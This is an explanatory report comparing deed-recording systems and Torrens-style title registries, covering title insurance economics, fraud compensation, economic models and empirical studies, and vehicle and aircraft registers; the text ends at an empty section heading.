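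These arrangements attracted little attention until borrowers began to default in large numbers. RealtyTrac, a property data company, counted about 2.9 million US properties with foreclosure filings in 2010. Companies now had to prove they were entitled to foreclose, and some had staff sign thousands of sworn statements without checking the facts. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. It covered many kinds of misconduct, and MERS was not responsible for all of them.

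Courts disagreed about MERS, partly because state laws differ:

- In *Landmark National Bank v. Kesler* (2009), a bank had bought a second mortgage through MERS without recording the transfer. The holder of the first mortgage foreclosed without notifying the bank or MERS, and the second mortgage was lost. Kansas's highest court let this stand.
- In *Jackson v. MERS* (2009), Minnesota's highest court held that lenders could foreclose without recording every transfer of the underlying debt.
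- In *Bevilacqua v. Rodriguez* (2011), a bank in Massachusetts had foreclosed before it received the mortgage from MERS, then sold the property. The state's highest court held that the buyer had no title, because the bank had none to sell.
- In *Bain v. Metropolitan Mortgage Group* (2012), Washington's highest court held that MERS could not be a lawful beneficiary under the state's deed-of-trust law if it did not hold the note.

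Several counties sued for their lost fees, but federal appeals courts ruled in 2013 and 2015 that the laws of Illinois and Pennsylvania did not require lenders to record mortgage transfers. A basic weakness of voluntary recording is that people file what protects them against rival claimants. Lenders thought that having MERS's name on the county record protected them enough, so they had little reason to pay for entries that would mainly have helped borrowers, courts and the public.

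MERS did make transfers cheaper, and its single database was easier to update than the files of thousands of counties. It survived the crisis, but since 2011 its rules have required members to transfer a mortgage out of its name before foreclosing.

### What title insurance pays for

Title insurers bear some of the cost of these weaknesses. *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), from the association of state insurance regulators (NAIC), shows how different their business is from property and casualty insurance, such as car and home cover.

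| Results for 2025 | Title insurance | Property and casualty insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums written directly | $18.6 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Claims and related costs, as a share of premiums | 4.4% | 66.5% |
| Other expenses, as a share of premiums | 98.5% | 25.8% |
| Return on surplus (insurers' own capital) | 22.2% | 12.6% |

Title insurers' costs exceeded their premiums, but income from other sources gave them a $1.3 billion profit. For the first quarter of 2026, ALTA (2026), the industry's trade association, reported $4.5 billion in premiums and nearly $151 million in claims paid, so claims were about 3.4% of premiums.

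Fraud and forgery account for a large share of the small amount that title insurers pay out. *Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance Industry* (2024), which ALTA commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman, found that they made up 21% of claim costs on residential policies from 2013 to 2022. The average fraud or forgery claim cost about $143,500, compared with $26,300 for other claims. If the same share applied in 2025, fraud and forgery costs would have equaled about 1% of premiums.

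Milliman also found that fraud and forgery made up 44% of the claims in one broad category for policies issued in 2022, up from an average of 19% for 2013 to 2020. That could reflect a real increase in impersonation. But it normally takes about four years for half of a policy year's losses to emerge, so the 2022 share could also be high because victims report fraud sooner than other problems.

### Do low payouts mean high prices?

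A title insurer can find an unpaid mortgage and have it cleared before issuing a policy, while a car insurer can't prevent most crashes. Good searching therefore raises a title insurer's expenses and lowers its claims. *Title Insurance Protecting Property at What Price* (2022) criticizes the industry but accepts that title insurance is valuable mainly for the claims it avoids, which makes the payout ratio less informative than it is for other insurance.

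The industry's own estimates of that value are hard to assess. First American's *How Title Insurance Protects Property Rights and the U.S. Real Estate Economy* estimates that without such preventive work, potential claims exposure would be about $600 billion a year, or about 32 times the premiums collected in 2025. But an insurer produced this estimate, and many defects that could lead to a claim never do.

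Critics reply that prevention doesn't justify whatever price insurers choose to charge. Four companies have about 85% of the market, and rates within a state are often nearly identical. Buyers usually let an estate agent, lender or lawyer choose the insurer. The Furman Center's *The White House's Focus on Closing Costs* calls this "reverse competition", in which insurers push costs up by competing to offer these intermediaries incentives.

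Careful searching and overcharging would both keep the payout ratio low, so the ratio can't settle the argument. Data on what agents spend on each search would help. In 2007, the US Government Accountability Office complained that state regulators had not collected such data, according to Inman's *Title industry under scrutiny again* (2007). Payments to agents, including what they keep from premiums, made up 72.6% of title insurers' operating expenses in 2025, but this figure does not separate the cost of searching from commissions and profit.

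The critics' case is strongest for refinancing, because the owner stays the same and somebody probably searched the title only a few years earlier. Fannie Mae has been testing waivers of title insurance for some of these loans. *Fannie Mae to expand title pilot on refinances* (Nunes, 2026) reports that the pilot was limited in June to selected refinances in some markets, with loans below 80% of the home's value. *Trump signs executive order targeting mortgage insurance and refinancing costs* (Sexton, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the housing finance regulator in October to expand the waivers.

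The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Title Insurers Stand In the Way of More Affordable Housing* (2025) estimated that a permanent programme would save borrowers up to $1,629 per loan. That must be a high-end case, because the average residential policy cost $1,063 in 2025.

In response, the industry cites Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance* (2025), which found that fraud and forgery caused 40.3% of claim costs on refinances but only 19.6% on purchases. The average refinance claim was also larger. But neither finding shows how often refinances lead to claims, which a lender would need to know to decide whether title insurance is worth buying. The expanded waivers could provide better evidence if Fannie Mae publishes its losses on loans without the insurance.

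## Conclusive title registries: registers that guarantee the answer

Waiving title insurance on a refinance leaves the county's land records as uncertain as before. Australia, England and most Canadian provinces address this uncertainty in the records themselves, by using conclusive title registries. In these registries, an official examines each transfer before entering it, and the entry settles who owns the land. People who lose land because of an entry can usually claim compensation.

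### From ships to land

The best-known version is the Torrens system, which Robert Torrens introduced in South Australia in 1858. McCormack explains that Torrens based it on the English method of registering ships. Each ship had a page showing its description, owner and any debts secured on it, and the owner kept a duplicate as proof of ownership. After a sale, the parties sent the transfer document and the duplicate to the registry, which prepared a new page in the buyer's name.

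Other British territories copied the system for land, including Tasmania and New South Wales in 1862 and New Zealand in 1870. England opened a title register of its own design in 1862.

A Torrens sale transfers the land only when the registry registers the new owner, unlike a sale under a recording system. Moss and Beck compare a file of deeds to a calculation that shows the working but leaves the reader to find the result, whereas a title register gives only the result.

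### First registration

Before a registry can guarantee an entry, somebody has to settle the land's earlier history. Ontario's *Land Titles Act* (1990) sets out one procedure:

1. The owner applies, and a land registrar examines the old deeds and other evidence.
2. The registrar notifies people who may be affected, such as neighbouring owners, and gives them time to object. Anyone with a claim to unregistered land can also file a caution in advance, which entitles them to notice of any application for the next five years.
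3. The province's Director of Titles decides any objections, and the parties can appeal to a court.
4. The registrar enters the owner, and the old recording statute stops applying to that land.

The registrar can approve a title whose history is technically open to objection if nobody is likely to disturb the owner's possession. In doubtful cases, the registrar can grant a qualified title, which leaves a specified claim open, or a possessory title, which leaves all existing claims open. After ten years, the holder of a possessory title can apply for a stronger one.

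An absolute title, the strongest grade, extinguishes most rights that are not on the register. For example, someone who bought a share of the land but never recorded the purchase can lose both the share and any compensation from the province's fund if they don't tell the registrar about it before first registration.

### A later sale

Later sales are simpler. If Ellen, the registered owner, sells her house to Frank, his lawyer can read her current entry instead of decades of deeds. The lawyer then sends the signed transfer to the registry, where staff check it, replace Ellen's name with Frank's and keep any mortgage that is still active. In the paper system, Ellen also had to hand over her duplicate certificate, and some offices compared her signature with a specimen on file.

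Checking every document takes a lot of work. HM Land Registry, which covers England and Wales, has 7,193 employees and processed 4.6 million changes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). It completes nearly half of applications within a week, but others wait for months. It typically sends about 800,000 requests a year to correct avoidable mistakes in applications.

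Software can do part of the checking. British Columbia's Land Title and Survey Authority (LTSA) examined about two-thirds of applications automatically in the same year, according to its *Management’s Discussion and Analysis Of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026).

### Mirror, curtain and indemnity

Lawyers usually describe the Torrens system with three principles:

- **Mirror:** the register accurately reflects the rights in the land.
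- **Curtain:** a buyer does not need to look behind the current entry at earlier transfers.
- **Indemnity:** people who lose out through fraud or registry errors receive compensation.

The curtain principle works only if a registered title stands despite defects in earlier transfers, a rule called indefeasibility. But protecting the buyer this way sometimes means taking land from its rightful owner, so the system needs to compensate that owner.

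### One forgery under two rules

Suppose again that a thief impersonates Ellen and sells her house to Gary, who sells it to Hana, and that both buyers are innocent. Ellen could reclaim the house under a recording system, but under a title register the outcome depends on when indefeasibility begins.

Under immediate indefeasibility, Gary's title is secure as soon as the registry enters his name. Under deferred indefeasibility, Ellen can have the register corrected while Gary still owns the house, because the transfer to him was forged. Once Hana has bought the house and registered her title, she keeps it because she relied on an existing entry.

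| When Ellen discovers the fraud | Immediate indefeasibility | Deferred indefeasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gary is the registered owner | Gary keeps the house; Ellen can claim compensation | Ellen gets the house back; Gary may be able to claim compensation |
| Hana is the registered owner | Hana keeps the house; Ellen can claim compensation | Hana keeps the house; Ellen can claim compensation |

Australia and New Zealand generally follow the immediate rule. In *Frazer v. Walker* (1967), a New Zealand woman had forged her husband's signature on a mortgage, and the lenders later sold the property. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, held that registration had made the mortgage valid despite the forgery. Saskatchewan also offers compensation to owners in Ellen's position. *Assurance Claims*, by ISC, the company that runs the province's land registry, describes compensation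 for former owners who lost title through an invalid transfer and cannot sue to recover the land.

The argument for the deferred rule is that Gary, or his lawyer, dealt with the thief and could have checked the thief's identity, while Hana had no such opportunity. The immediate rule gives Gary more certainty but makes every existing owner slightly less secure. The deferred rule seems fairer if Ellen still lives in the house, because money is a poor substitute for a home. That case seems weaker if the house was an empty investment property and Gary has lived there for ten years.

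Ontario now protects owners against many forgeries. Its Director of Titles and courts can correct the register if somebody registered a fraudulent document on or after 19 October 2006. *Family saga highlights why title insurance is a must* (Aaron, 2026) describes how Melissa Sanasie forged her parents' signatures in November 2022 to transfer their mortgage-free Toronto home to herself. Within days, she had borrowed C$760,000 against it from a lender that advertised a four-hour turnaround.

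The parents found out in early 2024, when a property tax bill arrived in their daughter's name. The court returned the house to them and cancelled the mortgage, noting that the lender had had a chance to detect the fraud. An appeal court upheld the decision in March 2026. The lender was in much the same position as Gary because it was the first innocent party to rely on the forgery.

This protection doesn't cover every dishonest transaction. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal holds mortgage not fraudulent despite misappropriated corporate authority* describes a mortgage granted by someone who had misused the authority to act for a company. The lender could enforce the mortgage because it did not meet the statute's narrow definition of a fraudulent instrument.

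### Exceptions to the guarantee

Registration does not protect a holder who took part in the fraud. If Gary had known that the seller was a thief, Ellen could have recovered the house from him even under the immediate rule.

A buyer who merely knows of somebody else's unregistered claim is a harder case. Torrens did not intend such knowledge alone to count as fraud, but McCormack reports that courts in New Zealand and western Canada have found fraud where the buyer knew of an earlier claim and intended to defeat it.

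Some rights, called overriding interests, bind a buyer even though they are not on the register. In Ontario they include unpaid property taxes, rights of way, short leases, builders' liens and certain rights of spouses. Recording systems can also miss the last three.

Registering every short lease would create a lot of work for little benefit. But each exception makes the register less complete, so a careful buyer still inspects the property and checks other public records.

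Registries also make mistakes. In 2016, an Ontario land registry office deleted 23 documents from one property's entry, including a mortgage that nobody had discharged, according to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice (2024). The owner agreed to sell the property in 2020, and the buyer arranged a new mortgage. The Rural Voice's *Land Registry Errors and the Land Titles Assurance Fund* (2025) reports that the court refused to restore the old mortgage against people who had no actual notice of it. The original lender was left to seek payment from the province's compensation fund. When a registry mistakenly issues two certificates for the same land, courts have generally upheld the earlier one.

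Many title registers also contain entries that the registry doesn't guarantee. Someone with a disputed claim can file a caveat, which warns buyers and preserves the claim while a court or registrar decides whether it is valid. McCormack notes that people have described caveats as a recording system within Torrens.

### What registries pay

Compensation costs very little compared with the fees that registries charge.

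| Year to 31 March 2026 | England and Wales | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation paid | £2,441,709 | C$7,000 |
| Compensation paid the year before | £1,623,932 | C$73,000 |
| Fees for registering or examining titles | £473.5 million | C$27.3 million |
| Compensation as a share of those fees | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Compensation cost about 9 pence for each of the more than 27 million registered titles in England and Wales. HM Land Registry paid 775 claims. Only five were for fraud and forgery, but they cost £932,886 including legal costs, or 38% of the total, and a single forged transfer accounted for £580,183 of that. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) gives four fraud payments totalling £398,964 for the previous year, or about 25% of that year's compensation.

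These payments understate how often people attempt fraud. HM Land Registry says it prevented fraudulent applications against property worth more than £63 million in 2025–26. The payments also exclude losses the registry does not cover. It settled 278 claims that year without paying anything, including two fraud claims valued at £985,000. Payments could rise sharply, since the registry received nine new fraud claims worth about £6 million.

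Older figures show how much payments can vary. Ontario's *Land Titles Assurance Fund decisions* (2014) lists three payments totalling about C$394,000 in 2006 and 28 totalling C$1.8 million in 2007, excluding claims that led to written decisions. In 2002, Aaron reported that the fund had to pay more than C$2 million after fraudsters took five titles, even though the owners got their titles back.

A small compensation fund can run out unless a government or insurer backs it. One claim emptied California's fund in 1937, and the state repealed its Torrens law in 1955. British Columbia has a C$6 million reserve backed by insurance. Ontario's government must add money from general revenue if the fund there falls below C$1 million.

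### The slow route to full coverage

England's register opened more than 160 years ago but made little progress towards nationwide coverage until after a 1925 reform. It now covers more than 90% of the land in England and Wales. Unregistered land usually enters the register when somebody sells or mortgages it, so land that a family, church or university has held for generations may still be unregistered.

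HM Land Registry received 67,490 applications for first registration in 2025–26 and earned £19.9 million from them, or about £295 each. The £295 doesn't include what owners paid their lawyers and surveyors.

A country that already has a working recording system may find the change especially hard to justify. McCormack observed in 1992 that most places using Torrens had been British colonies with no established public title records. At that time, no major independent jurisdiction had fully replaced an entrenched recording system with a title register. Ontario has since moved nearly all its land to title registration, so a large conversion is possible. Scotland began replacing its centuries-old register of deeds with a title register, but Moss and Beck report that after 33 years it adopted a hybrid of the two.

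### Why Cook County gave up

Illinois passed the first American Torrens law in 1895, and nineteen other states eventually followed. The Illinois courts struck down that law, but a second one survived, and Cook County, which includes Chicago, opened its register in 1899.

Under almost all the American laws, an owner had to go to court to register land for the first time. Registration was generally optional, and the ordinary recording system continued alongside it. An owner who registered therefore paid for a court case that would mostly benefit later buyers.

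Registration didn't remove the need for other checks. The federal government refused to register its own claims, such as tax liens, so buyers had to look for those elsewhere. Fannie Mae usually required title insurance before buying a mortgage, even on registered land.

Staff at Cook County's title register had to judge the legal effect of each document before accepting it. According to McCormack, the register failed because the government never provided enough resources to do this efficiently. Illinois abolished the register effective 1 January 1992, after more than 90 years.

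Supporters of Torrens have blamed its failure in the US on the cost of first registration and opposition from the title industry. McCormack agrees that first registration was expensive, but puts more weight on the inertia of the recording system and the cost of running a register. He doubts that the industry's opposition mattered much.

Running costs do not have to force a register to close. The one in Minnesota's Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, was at least paying for itself when McCormack visited in 1990, partly because the county charged high enough fees. But it also saved money by skipping the forgery checks that Cook County made, relying instead on the requirement that sellers produce the owner's certificate.

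In 1992, only four other states made substantial use of Torrens: Hawaii, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Ohio. All four still have registers alongside ordinary recording. Even in Hawaii, where registration was probably most common, slightly under half of parcels were registered when McCormack wrote.

### Limits on compensation

A compensation fund may pay only after the claimant has tried everything else. In Ontario, an owner who loses land through fraud can claim compensation only if they cannot recover enough from the people responsible, took the precautions that the Director of Titles requires, and apply within six years of the loss. The fund pays nothing to people whose own neglect substantially contributed to the loss. Such neglect can include failing to register a notice of their claim.

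Ontario's *O. Reg. 296/26* (2026) also excludes a large group of potential claimants. Since 28 August 2026, it has barred new claims from mortgage lenders who lose their interest through a fraudulent document. A lender deceived by someone like Sanasie now has to sue those responsible or rely on private insurance. This gives lenders a stronger reason to verify identities, which seems sensible because they can refuse to lend until they are satisfied.

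Private title insurance also covers some problems that a fund normally does not, such as overriding interests, zoning violations and a neighbour's building that crosses the boundary. Insurers typically don't require the customer to sue anyone else first. Lenders may buy policies to avoid a survey or some searches. One disadvantage is that a policy has a maximum payout, whereas the American funds McCormack studied set no fixed limit on individual claims.

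Sanasie's parents had no title insurance. They got their house back, but the appeal decision came about two years after the fraud was discovered. The trial court ordered their daughter to pay C$90,000 towards their legal costs and C$150,000 in punitive damages, which they would still have to collect from her.

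## What comparisons of the two land systems show

Careful title checks keep payouts low but cost money, so a fair comparison of the two land systems has to add what owners spend on protection to what they still lose.

### The owner's choice

*The Choice of Titling System in Land* (Arruñada and Garoupa, 2004) compares the two systems with an economic model. In the model, a landowner can keep the deeds private, file them in a recording system, or register the land in a conclusive title registry.

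Let V be what the land would be worth with a perfect title. Doubts about the title reduce that value by a fraction θ, which covers both the risk of losing the land and the extra cost or failure of later sales. The three options leave the owner with:

- Private deeds: (1 − θ₀)V
- Recording: (1 − θ₁)V − R
- Registration: (1 − θ₂)V − Q

R is the owner's cost of recording, and Q is the owner's cost of registering. Arruñada and Garoupa assume that registration costs more than recording (Q > R) and protects better (θ₂ < θ₁ < θ₀). Even a registered owner faces some risk, because the registry could make a mistake later. In the basic model, buyers know as much about the title as sellers do, owners care only about average outcomes, and the fees are the same for cheap and expensive land.

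An owner prefers registration to recording if (θ₁ − θ₂)V > Q − R. If θ stands only for the chance of losing the land, the rule becomes:

(chance of loss under recording − chance under registration) × value at stake > extra cost of registration

Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected loss is 5% of the land's value with private deeds, 1% with recording and 0.2% with registration. Recording costs $200 and registration $1,200. For a $20,000 parcel, registration prevents $160 more in expected losses than recording does, which doesn't justify the extra $1,000. For a $500,000 parcel, it prevents $4,000 more, so it is worth paying for. The two options break even at $125,000.

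| Value of parcel | Net gain from recording | Net gain from registering | Best option | What the owner does if registration is the only public system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $600 | −$240 | Record | Keeps the deeds private |
| $60,000 | $2,200 | $1,680 | Record | Registers |
| $500,000 | $19,800 | $22,800 | Register | Registers |

The gains are relative to keeping the deeds private.

### The choice for a whole country

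In the model, a government offers either recording or registration, and owners can still stay out. Arruñada and Garoupa conclude that registration is more efficient when the reduction in expected losses outweighs its higher initial cost. Because some owners stay out, the comparison has three parts, and registration is better if

C > A + B

A is the loss on cheap parcels whose owners would have recorded their deeds but won't pay to register. B is the loss on mid-priced parcels whose owners register, although recording would have been better value. C is the gain on valuable parcels, which recording would protect too little.

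By the figures above, choosing registration over recording loses $600 on each $20,000 parcel (A) and $520 on each $60,000 parcel (B), but gains $3,000 on each $500,000 parcel (C). A rural district with 70 cheap, 20 mid-priced and 10 valuable parcels would lose $52,400 and gain $30,000. A city district with 10 cheap, 20 mid-priced and 70 valuable parcels would lose $16,400 and gain $210,000. The better system can therefore differ between parts of the same country.

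In the model, if registration prevents more loss per dollar than recording does, it is the better choice for all land worth bringing into a public system, even the cheapest.

These calculations count an owner's loss as a loss to society. In the full model, society usually loses less than the owner, because somebody else gets the land. Owners therefore tend to buy more protection than is worthwhile for society, and Arruñada and Garoupa use this to justify charging more than the service costs. Because high charges also push cheap land out of the system, Arruñada and Garoupa suggest lower prices or a cheaper grade of registration for owners who might otherwise stay out.

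Some evidence fits the prediction about land values. *The Economics of Land Title Reform* (Miceli and Kieyah, 2002) cites district-level research in Kenya, which found that owners of land with better rainfall were more likely to register. In Spain between 1900 and 1944, owners could register either full ownership or a weaker possessory right, and Arruñada reports that land registered under the weaker right was worth less.

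### Why other models favour registration

In earlier models, Thomas Miceli and colleagues generally found registration superior. Arruñada and Garoupa attribute this to two assumptions in particular: that owners cannot stay out of the public system, and that the current holder values the land more than a rival claimant does. The second assumption makes a rule that lets the holder keep the land look efficient.

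Adding title insurance to the model makes recording more attractive. Registration has its greatest advantage for valuable land, but owners of such land can pay for a thorough search, which reduces that advantage. Private searching may be expensive, however. Arruñada notes that American title companies keep their own copies of public records, and cites an estimate that these databases account for up to half of the companies' costs.

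Registration also encourages building, since owners invest more in land they expect to keep. It can increase sales too. If buyers can't tell good titles from bad ones, they offer a price that reflects the average risk, and owners with good titles may refuse to sell. A guarantee reduces this problem. But underinvestment and lost sales are worst on land outside the public system, so a registry that drives cheap land out makes both worse there. The net effect in the model is unclear.

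The weakest assumption is that registration always protects better than recording. Arruñada and Garoupa call the supporting evidence scant and accept that a badly run registry would perform worse than good recording with title insurance. Their model compares well-run versions of both systems, so it is useful for understanding the legal rules but not for predicting how well a particular government's registry would work.

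### Property prices in Cook County

Because Cook County ran both systems at once, researchers can compare properties in the same market and under the same state courts. *A Question of Title* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2008) examines 2,363 sales of commercial and industrial property there in 1986–87 and 1990–91. Only 206 of the properties were in the Torrens register.

Owners with doubtful titles have the most to gain from registration, so simply comparing the prices of registered and unregistered properties would be misleading. The researchers estimated each property's probability of being registered from facts such as its age, size and location. They used this probability, along with a correction for self-selection, to estimate the effect of registration on price.

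The estimated effect of registration on sale price was positive for commercial property and negative for industrial property. After allowing for self-selection, registered properties of both kinds sold for more than they would have under recording. Recorded industrial properties also sold for more than they would have if registered, as the theory predicts. But recorded commercial properties would have sold for more if registered, which the researchers found puzzling.

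The size of the estimates is a bigger problem. The coefficients on the registration variable were 2.12 for commercial property and −2.37 for industrial property, on a log price scale. Taken literally and ignoring the self-selection term, these coefficients imply that registration would multiply a commercial property's price by about eight and cut an industrial property's price by about 90%. Title risk could hardly explain such large differences. The coefficients probably reflect something else about the areas where registered land was common.

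*Title Systems and Land Values* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2002), an earlier study of undeveloped land in the county, found that registered land sold for more than it would have under recording, and that recorded land would have gained from registration. Arruñada raised a related objection to this study, doubting that owners were really choosing between the systems by the 1980s. Owners had to go to court to join the register and were not allowed to leave it, and in some areas nearly all the land had long been in one system. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, owners filed only 163 new registrations between 1967 and 1977.

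The same objection applies to the 2008 study. One of its strongest predictors of registration was having more than five registered properties within a mile. Miceli and colleagues suggest that title problems affected whole neighbourhoods, but the pattern could equally reflect decisions that developers made generations earlier.

Title insurance further complicates the comparison. Arruñada notes that two years after the period the earlier study covered, buyers took out title insurance in 95% of transactions involving registered land. The price of registered land therefore reflected a public guarantee and, usually, a private policy.

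### Costs in Cook County

Studies of the county's running costs also disagree. Miceli and Kieyah report the economist Joseph Janczyk's estimate that moving the whole county to Torrens would save $76 million in 1976 dollars, after deducting the cost of the switch. The county already had 1.3 million parcels in 1937, so the saving would have been at most about $58 per parcel unless the number had fallen. This saving covers all future years combined, and a modest error in the estimated cost of switching could eliminate it.

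Blair Shick and Irving Plotkin, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, concluded from American experience that registration was more expensive and less effective. The title insurers' association, ALTA, included a summary of the firm's Torrens study in information packets for members of Congress. ALTA's use of the study is a reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't show that the industry influenced the findings.

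The two conclusions may be compatible, because Janczyk estimated the costs of a much larger register than the one Shick and Plotkin observed. A register has fixed costs, such as offices and records, which it can spread over more parcels as it grows. If these were $10 million a year and each parcel cost another $20, the average cost per parcel would be $120 with 100,000 parcels but $30 with a million.

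Miceli and Kieyah show that voluntary registration can stall for this reason. Each owner compares the current fee with the benefit to their own land and ignores how joining would reduce everyone else's costs. A register can therefore stay small and expensive even if every owner would be better off with all the land in it. Starting with the low fee that would be possible if all the land were registered may not fix this, because owners with good titles may still gain too little to join.

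Registration was optional under the American laws. In 1978, about 18–20% of land was registered in Cook County and 40% in Ramsey County, Minnesota, the highest share among the four counties that Miceli and Kieyah list. England made registration compulsory in stages, and its register grew much larger.

Cook County's experience is therefore better evidence about a small, optional and understaffed register than about the Torrens rule itself. Comparing the two systems within one county holds the courts and the property market roughly constant, but the systems still differ in both their legal rule and the quality of the office that runs them.

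### Comparisons between countries

Arruñada has also compared average results for two groups of European Union countries, one with recording systems and the other with title registers. *An Empirical Test on the Differences between Recordation and Registration* (Malberti, 2013) reports that registration appeared both more effective and cheaper. Arruñada warned against treating the differences as causal because the samples were small. Countries with title registers might also have better courts or more efficient public offices, and simple averages can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the legal rule.

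Malberti suggests studying France and Italy, which each use two kinds of register. France kept the German-style land register in Alsace-Moselle after the First World War, and Italy kept the Austrian system in its new provinces. Comparing regions within one country would hold more of the legal background constant. Arruñada replies that those regions may have to follow national court procedures designed for recording. If so, they could miss some benefits of clear titles, such as faster foreclosure, and a comparison would understate what registration can achieve.

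The World Bank reached a more neutral conclusion in its Doing Business project, which ranked countries on how easily a company could transfer property. It found no statistically significant difference between the rankings of countries with deed systems and those with title systems, and said that the two "can be equally efficient".

That finding covers only the number of procedures, the time and the cost of a transfer. A country could score well by quickly recording deeds that later prove worthless. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that the systems perform equally, because other large differences between countries could hide a moderate effect. The World Bank discontinued the project in 2021 after investigations into manipulated data for several countries.

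The project's examples show how much administration and tax policy can matter. Over five years, Denmark cut the time for a transfer from 42 days to four by digitising and reorganising its registry. Mauritius replaced a charge of 10% of the property's value with a flat duty of about $28. Neither reform required changing the rule about who keeps the land after a forgery.

Arruñada makes a similar point about registries with the same basic legal effect. Cook County, Puerto Rico and England all had long delays and salaried staff whose pay did not depend on performance. England's registry became much more productive after the government made it a semi-independent agency in 1990, while Cook County's closed. Buyers in Puerto Rico turned to title insurance. Until a delayed registry completes an entry, it offers little more than a recording system, because it can give the waiting document priority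 but cannot guarantee the title.

### What researchers have measured

In the table, "measured" means published figures exist for at least one place, which may not be typical. "Argued" means the answer is based on legal rules, case histories or economic reasoning.

| Issue | Recording system | Conclusive title registry |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Unknown: US totals combine deed forgery with other property fraud | Measured for compensated claims only; the full amount is unknown |
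| Gaps | Argued: people leave documents unfiled and clerks misindex others, but nobody has a reliable count | Measured for coverage: over 90% of land in England and Wales; the number of binding rights left off the register is unknown |
| Entry cost | Argued: low, because nobody has to settle the title before filing | Measured: about £295 in fees per first registration in England and Wales, excluding lawyers and surveyors |
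| Later transaction cost | Measured in part: an average US residential title policy cost $1,063 in 2025 | Argued: lower in a well-run registry, because buyers can skip the old deeds |
| Who bears an error | Argued: often the innocent buyer, or the buyer's title insurer | Argued: often the compensation fund, although an innocent owner may lose the land and some claimants get nothing |
| Dependence on a competent registrar | Argued: moderate, because private searchers judge the documents but still need an accurate index | Argued: high, because delays and mistakes directly affect who holds the title |

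## Registers for vehicles, aircraft, secured loans and patents

Land is relatively easy to register because it stays in one place and nobody can copy it. Cars and aircraft cross borders, a shop's stock changes every day, and a patent has no physical form. All of these have registers, but none of the four described here guarantees ownership as a Torrens land register does.

### Vehicles and title washing

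Every modern car has a 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN). In the US, a state agency issues a certificate of title for the car that names its owner and any lender with a claim on the car. The certificate is evidence of ownership but not conclusive, so someone who unknowingly buys a stolen car normally has to give it back. Without a title, an owner generally can't get number plates, and a lender whose claim is missing from the certificate may lose out to other creditors.

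A title may also carry a brand, which is a warning such as "salvage" or "flood". Brands lower a car's price, so dishonest sellers try to remove them. KERA News (2006) described fraudsters re-registering flooded cars in states with looser laws, sometimes in two or three states in turn, until the warning disappeared. This practice, called title washing, resembles licence laundering in AI.

Criminals also tamper with the VIN itself. A U.S. Senate report describes one version of the fraud, in which a thief puts the VIN from a wrecked car on a similar stolen one, then gets a clean title in a state that doesn't mark wrecks on titles. The stolen car is then sold with the wrecked car's title.

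In 1992, Congress passed a law to create a national vehicle title database, now called the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS). States must check the VINs of cars from other states before issuing new titles, according to the Wyoming Department of Transportation's *NMVTIS Manual*. States were slow to join. The Department of Justice's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS)* (2009) counted 37 participating states, with nearly 75% of US vehicles. In 2019, Idaho, Maryland, Massachusetts and Vermont were still working towards full participation, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System*.

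Insurers, junk yards and salvage yards must also report to the database, so it doesn't rely only on car owners to disclose damage. But Auto Remarketing's *NAAA sees 4 states reclassifying clean-title vehicles to salvage* explains that these reports don't require states to brand a title. A buyer who checks only the title certificate may therefore miss a warning in the database.

No published study appears to have measured how much fraud the database prevents. AAMVA (2019), the association of motor vehicle agencies that operates it, projected that it could save $4 billion to $11.3 billion a year. Title washing continued after the database opened. Vehicle Remarketing's *Emerging Scam Plagues Nearly 800,000 Used-Cars* (2014) reported an estimate by Carfax that nearly 800,000 cars on American roads might have washed titles. Carfax sells vehicle history reports, so it benefits when buyers worry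 about title washing. Without a comparable estimate from before the database opened, we can't tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk.

### Aircraft and the Cape Town registry

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, an aircraft that flies internationally must display its nationality and registration marks, and it can't be registered in two countries at once. But registration doesn't necessarily settle who owns the aircraft. In US law, a registration certificate isn't evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute.

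When an airline defaults on a loan or lease, its jet may be in a country whose courts don't recognise a foreign mortgage. The Cape Town Convention and its Aircraft Protocol, both adopted in 2001, created an International Registry for claims such as mortgages and leases on larger aircraft and engines. The treaty took effect for aircraft in 2006 and had 87 member states in April 2026, according to UNIDROIT (2026), the intergovernmental organisation that keeps its official records.

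To register a claim, a lender identifies the airframe or engine by its manufacturer, model and serial number, and the airline consents electronically. The International Registry ranks claims on a "first-to-file" basis, a race rule like the one a few US states still use for land. A bank that registers first therefore ranks first even if it knew about an earlier mortgage. The rule seems less harsh for aircraft lenders than for home buyers, because the lenders have lawyers and can register before they pay out any money.

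The registry doesn't check whether a mortgage is valid, so an entry establishes a claim's rank but doesn't prove that the claim exists. The treaty makes the operator pay for losses caused by its own errors or by faults in the system. This guarantee is narrower than a Torrens register's, but much cheaper to provide because nobody has to examine each aircraft's history.

The first registered claim also does not always rank highest, because member states can declare that certain unregistered claims take priority. For example, Afghanistan's declaration, as reproduced by UNIDROIT, gives priority to some unpaid workers and to repairers who still have the aircraft.

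The benefits depend on national courts as well. The Aviation Working Group, which represents aircraft manufacturers, lessors and lenders, argues that the treaty has little effect unless it prevails over conflicting national law. India joined in 2008, but when the airline Go First entered insolvency in May 2023, a moratorium stopped lessors from taking back their aircraft. They waited almost a year for a court to order the aviation regulator to deregister the planes. India passed a law in 2025 to give the treaty precedence.

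The same industry group estimated that the registry would save air transport $161 billion between 2009 and 2030, according to AviationPros' *Aircraft Equipment Registry Passes Half Million Milestone*. The group's members benefit from the treaty, and the Go First case suggests that savings will vary by country.

### Secured loans and notice filing

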